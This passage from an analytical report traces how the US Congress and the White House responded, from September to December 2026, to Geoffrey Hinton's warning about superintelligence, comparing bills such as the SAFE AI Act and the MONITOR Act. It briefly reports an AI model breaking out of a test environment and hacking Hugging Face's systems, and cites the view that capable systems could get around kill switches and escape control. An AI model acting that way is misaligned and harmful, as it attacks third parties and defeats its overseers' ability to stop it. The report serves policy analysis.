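- By 7:18 p.m., Paul had objected, because Touchberry's article about it was already online.

Miller writes that Kennedy made his attempt on "Wednesday night", which would put the exchange after the briefing, probably between about 5 p.m. and 7:18 p.m. But "night" is imprecise, and there is no exact time for the exchange, so the two events could have overlapped.

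Paul could therefore have heard about Hinton's warning before he objected, but his reported arguments were all about Kennedy's bill and how Kennedy was trying to pass it. The idea that he was answering Hinton seems to come from the unreliable automatic summary attached to Fourlis's article.

Hinton and Paul both had doubts about kill switches. Paul feared that requiring them would interfere with harmless software, while Hinton thought a sufficiently intelligent system would get around them.

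### Sanders's bill of 23 September

Sanders unveiled his own bill a week after the briefing. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Sanders and Casar had promised this bill on 3 September, and their summary had already included the permanent ban and a new cabinet-level agency. Sanders had been moving towards such a bill since at least August, when he told AI companies to pause or face action from the Senate, as TechSpot reported. Hinton's warning strengthened his argument for the bill but was not the reason he wrote it.

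It is unclear who co-sponsored the bill. Barrett writes that "lawmakers" unveiled it, and Casar had been Sanders's partner from the start. There is no public sign that any senator who had not previously supported a ban signed on after attending the briefing, though that would be good evidence that Hinton had persuaded someone.

A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have been slow to set up, even with wide support. Congress last created a cabinet department, the Department of Homeland Security, in 2002. President George W. Bush signed that law more than 14 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most of the department's agencies joined it in March 2003. If Hinton was right about the year, a new department created at the same pace would have come too late.

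Sanders and Casar addressed this in their summary by proposing to pause advanced AI development until the new agency was running and had set its rules. A slow start would therefore lengthen the pause rather than leave companies unregulated in the meantime.

Sanders's bill had little chance of passing in that Congress. No party leader in either chamber had backed a pause before the briefing, and Kennedy could not get a much milder requirement past his own party. The bill was more likely to make the other proposals look moderate and give Democrats something to debate before the next Congress. On the day Sanders unveiled it, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act on AI. An international agreement would be the best answer to Johnson's complaint that a halt would make the United States lose its edge over China, but Congress could not produce one by passing a bill.

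### What party leaders did

On the day of the briefing, Johnson cancelled the votes planned for 17 September and sent House members home until after the election. He had already cancelled votes for the last two weeks of the month. "The House has done its work," he told reporters, according to a CBS News report that Mark quotes. Members would be away from Washington for more than six weeks, over a tenth of the year that Hinton thought Congress had left.

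CBS News said the early departure would spare members controversial votes and fighting within their party, and Johnson said they should go home and make their case to voters. He was not responding to Hinton. One of the last bills the House expected to vote on would protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. That bill addresses a real complaint about AI, but not the danger that people could lose control of it.

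Lower (2026) reported in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, for the conservative site RedState, that other Republican leaders called AI "fearmongering" a political hoax and urged calm and dialogue. Republicans in the Senate did not have the "happy consensus" that Lower's headline described. Kennedy had just called the risk real, Tillis had disputed Trump's use of the word "hoax" and Paul had offered to set up a committee to study superintelligence. Most Republicans did seem to agree that Congress should not pass a major AI law that month, though for different reasons.

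It is unclear whether the White House meeting with AI executives took place by the end of September. Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were arranging it, possibly within a week. The meeting could have mattered more than any speech in Congress, because Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves and Trump could have pressed them for specific promises. But private promises would have had the same problem as the promises Sanders complained about in August, because each company would still decide for itself when its conditions had been met.

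### Work that had begun before the briefing

Senators had been negotiating the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill for weeks before Hinton spoke. Gold had reported beforehand, as had Gold and Wu, that the talks might move forward in the week of the briefing. So even if the senators had published a text the morning after the briefing, it would not have been a response to Hinton.

Many senators had already concluded that nothing would pass soon. Before the briefing, members of both parties told the Associated Press that no bill would move, according to Stanciuc's summary. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the unfinished work in Congress, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gave a more general explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

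Hinton called the Hugging Face breach a small Chernobyl because he wanted people to act on a minor accident before a major one happened. But if Warner's rule is right, Congress usually waits for the major one. If an AI system has escaped human control by then, it might be too late for a law to help.

Hawley held a public hearing on AI on 30 September, two weeks after the briefing. Kokotajlo testified, and senators had a chance to discuss recursive self-improvement on the record. But Hawley had opened his investigation of OpenAI six days before Hinton's briefing and had been asking for government testing of AI models for a year, so he did not need Hinton to persuade him that the subject was important.

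## What Congress did with the warning from October to early December 2026

Congress passed no law on frontier models between October and 4 December 2026. House members spent October campaigning, and on 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. By early December members had put forward three new or revised proposals for regulating frontier models. Unlike the leading bills of September, none would override stronger state laws.

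### Anthropic's draft bill

The main legislative news of October was a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Obernolte and Trahan had used much the same thresholds in July.

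Advocates of AI safety still disliked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop, which can happen when a law replaces broad existing powers with a narrower one. He also feared that a weak law would prevent a stronger one later.

By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was awkward for the company, because Amodei had called only five weeks earlier for governments to help slow the industry. Anthropic may have been aiming for a bill that a Republican Congress would pass. If so, the election soon gave the company reason to reconsider.

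### The midterm elections

Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures cited the morning after the election in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Hashim thought the party might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

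Analysts disagreed about how much AI had affected the midterm results. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

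Some figures support the second side. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people can call an issue a major factor and still vote as they would have without it. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Voters went against the data-centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but those results are weak evidence of support for Hinton's view of superintelligence.

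By Gage's count, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on campaigns, and $44.4 million of that came from groups that wanted more safety rules or opposed the big AI companies. All 11 candidates those groups tried to defeat lost, though that record is less impressive if most of them were Republicans, who were losing all over the country.

The result matters a great deal for AI law because Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that made their private negotiations important, and Cantwell would be in line to lead Cruz's committee. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

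The new majority still won't be able to pass a law alone. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) pointed out that Trump keeps his veto. To override it with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, if they reach 261 seats in the House, 29 Republicans there.

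Hashim nonetheless predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The same article reports that Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was more cautious. Newton recalled that Congress had argued about social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful rules, and had left the job mainly to judges and juries. AI is also advancing much faster than social media did, so a similar delay would do more harm.

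### What Senate Democrats asked for

The election also started a contest for majority leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced in November that he would run against Schumer, and John Hickenlooper of Colorado used the contest to press both of them on AI. In a letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

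Hickenlooper wanted outside evaluation of AI models and protection against cyberattacks and biological threats. He also suggested that senators "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", so that AI systems could not advance on their own beyond people's ability to control them. Hinton had described a very similar danger in September. Hickenlooper did not explain what a ban would prohibit at companies whose AI already writes most of their code.

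He also proposed a select committee on AI, as Gallego had before the briefing. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. As leader, he would also move bipartisan safety bills through the Senate and have the existing committees oversee the industry. His bills would require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create.

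In September, Kennedy had rejected the idea of a committee because he thought it would cause delay. Van Hollen's plan partly addresses that objection, since he wanted enforceable rules immediately and a longer-term system afterwards. But Van Hollen was also asking colleagues for their votes, and a candidate risks little by proposing an ambitious plan.

On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be safely released. Four senators demanded action, as Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reported the next day:

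- Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies "now".
- Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year.
- Van Hollen said that Congress had to step up.
- Sanders again asked for a pause in advanced AI development.

Schatz was criticizing the obvious plan for his own party, which was to wait for its majority. Waiting would probably produce a stronger law, but he thought the danger was too close for that. Until January, however, Democrats needed Republican help to bring a bill to the floor. In the statements Mills quoted, only Sanders asked for a pause, so his position had not become the party's.

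### The three proposals of early December

On 19 November Trahan released a detailed summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They published a discussion draft in early December. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

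On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and how far the government can control development.

| Proposal | Backers | Stage on 4 December | Who evaluates models | Main difference from the others |
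|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Summary published 19 November | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Announced 3 December | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for developers and possible limits on the speed of development |

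None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. This is the biggest change since September, and Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

That may be too optimistic, because Democrats wrote most of these proposals and the White House had spent the summer asking for the opposite. Maloy's position is better evidence. She is a Republican, and she wanted to leave room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office.

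Trahan seems to have lost some support by making the change. Her July bill had three sponsors from each party. Obernolte, who led that bill with her, had not formally joined the new version, although she said they were still talking. He had wanted preemption from the start, so a bill without it probably appeals to him much less.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would shift the burden of proof from the government to the company. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company that received an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce had to justify the order, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). Under a licensing system, the company has to get permission first, so a slow or undecided regulator delays the release. This is safer if the regulator is competent, but of the three systems it is the easiest to misuse against a company the government dislikes. Approval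 before release would not by itself cover a model that a company uses only internally.

The SAFE AI Act deals with that gap better, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. The July breach happened during a test, so this requirement might not have prevented it, but evaluators already working at OpenAI would have had a better chance of noticing it than anyone outside. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI.

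The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

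Such limits would be hard to enforce. Researchers do not agree on how to measure the growth of a model's capabilities. The computing power that goes into a model is easier to measure, but companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. CAISI would also be allowed but not required to set limits, so a president who thought the danger was exaggerated could leave the power unused.

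The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Senate leaders for in September. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards they wanted.

### Trump's position

Two days before the briefing, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

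On 19 November, however, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These statements are consistent if Trump is willing to control AI companies himself but does not want Congress to prescribe how, as his posts in September suggested. His administration had also been intervening for months. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Hashim and colleagues therefore write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

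The task force has moved faster than Congress. It gave frontier developers until 31 December, three and a half months after the briefing, to hire external safety auditors. The original FRONTIER Act would have required verifiers much later. But Trump's administration can drop the deadline as quickly as it set it. A law would take longer to pass but would be harder to abandon. Auditors are also much less useful if nobody has to act on what they find.

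### The calendar and Hinton's year

A year from the briefing ends on 16 September 2027. By 4 December 2026, when the three proposals were under consideration, 79 days of that year had passed, more than a fifth of it.

Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress begins in January. If it starts on 3 January, the date in the Constitution, it will have about eight and a half months before Hinton's year ends. The August recess usually takes up about one of those months.

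That is enough time to pass a law if party leaders want one, and under Hashim's forecast Congress would do so with months to spare. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, ten months after Hinton's year ends. For them to take effect by the end of that year, Trump would have had to sign the bill by March 2026, six months before Hinton's warning.

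A January signing is also very optimistic. If Congress took until the last day of Hinton's year, the main measures would begin in March 2029, after Trump's term ends. On Kokotajlo's estimate, the odds are about even that AI companies will have automated their own research before then.

Hashim and colleagues call the delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. But the government would need time to hire evaluators who understand frontier models, and the companies would be trying to hire the same people. Congress could shorten the wait for simpler duties, such as incident reports, and give the regulator longer for the rest.

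The exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders, which would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the Act by September 2027, the government could legally halt a dangerous model within Hinton's year, but it would not yet have the evaluators to tell it when to do so.

### Whether lawmakers cited Hinton

The main letters and statements from these weeks do not mention Hinton or his deadline. Hickenlooper wrote of warnings from "AI experts", and Beyer of "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs gave a more specific reason for the SAFE AI Act, saying that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", a reference to that summer's events. The four senators Mills quoted on 25 November were reacting to news from inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

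There is no good evidence that Hinton's warning led to any of the three proposals. He was presumably one of the experts Beyer and Hickenlooper had in mind, and someone in Congress may well have quoted him, since members talk about AI in so many hearings, interviews and posts.

Two of them clearly have earlier origins. Trahan was revising a bill from July. Schiff was already working on AI legislation three days before the briefing, when he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His licensing scheme resembles the "FDA for AI" that Tegmark wanted, but Schiff could as easily have taken it from the administration's practice.

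The SAFE AI Act's limits on the speed of development match Hinton's argument best. But they match Amodei's essay of 12 September at least as well, because Amodei had proposed limits on the rate of progress, while Hinton's reported remarks after the briefing contain no such plan.

By late November, even Sanders, who had brought Hinton to the Capitol, was relying on other people's warnings. When he renewed his call for a pause, he wrote, "The humans who are creating AI fear it could soon escape their own control."
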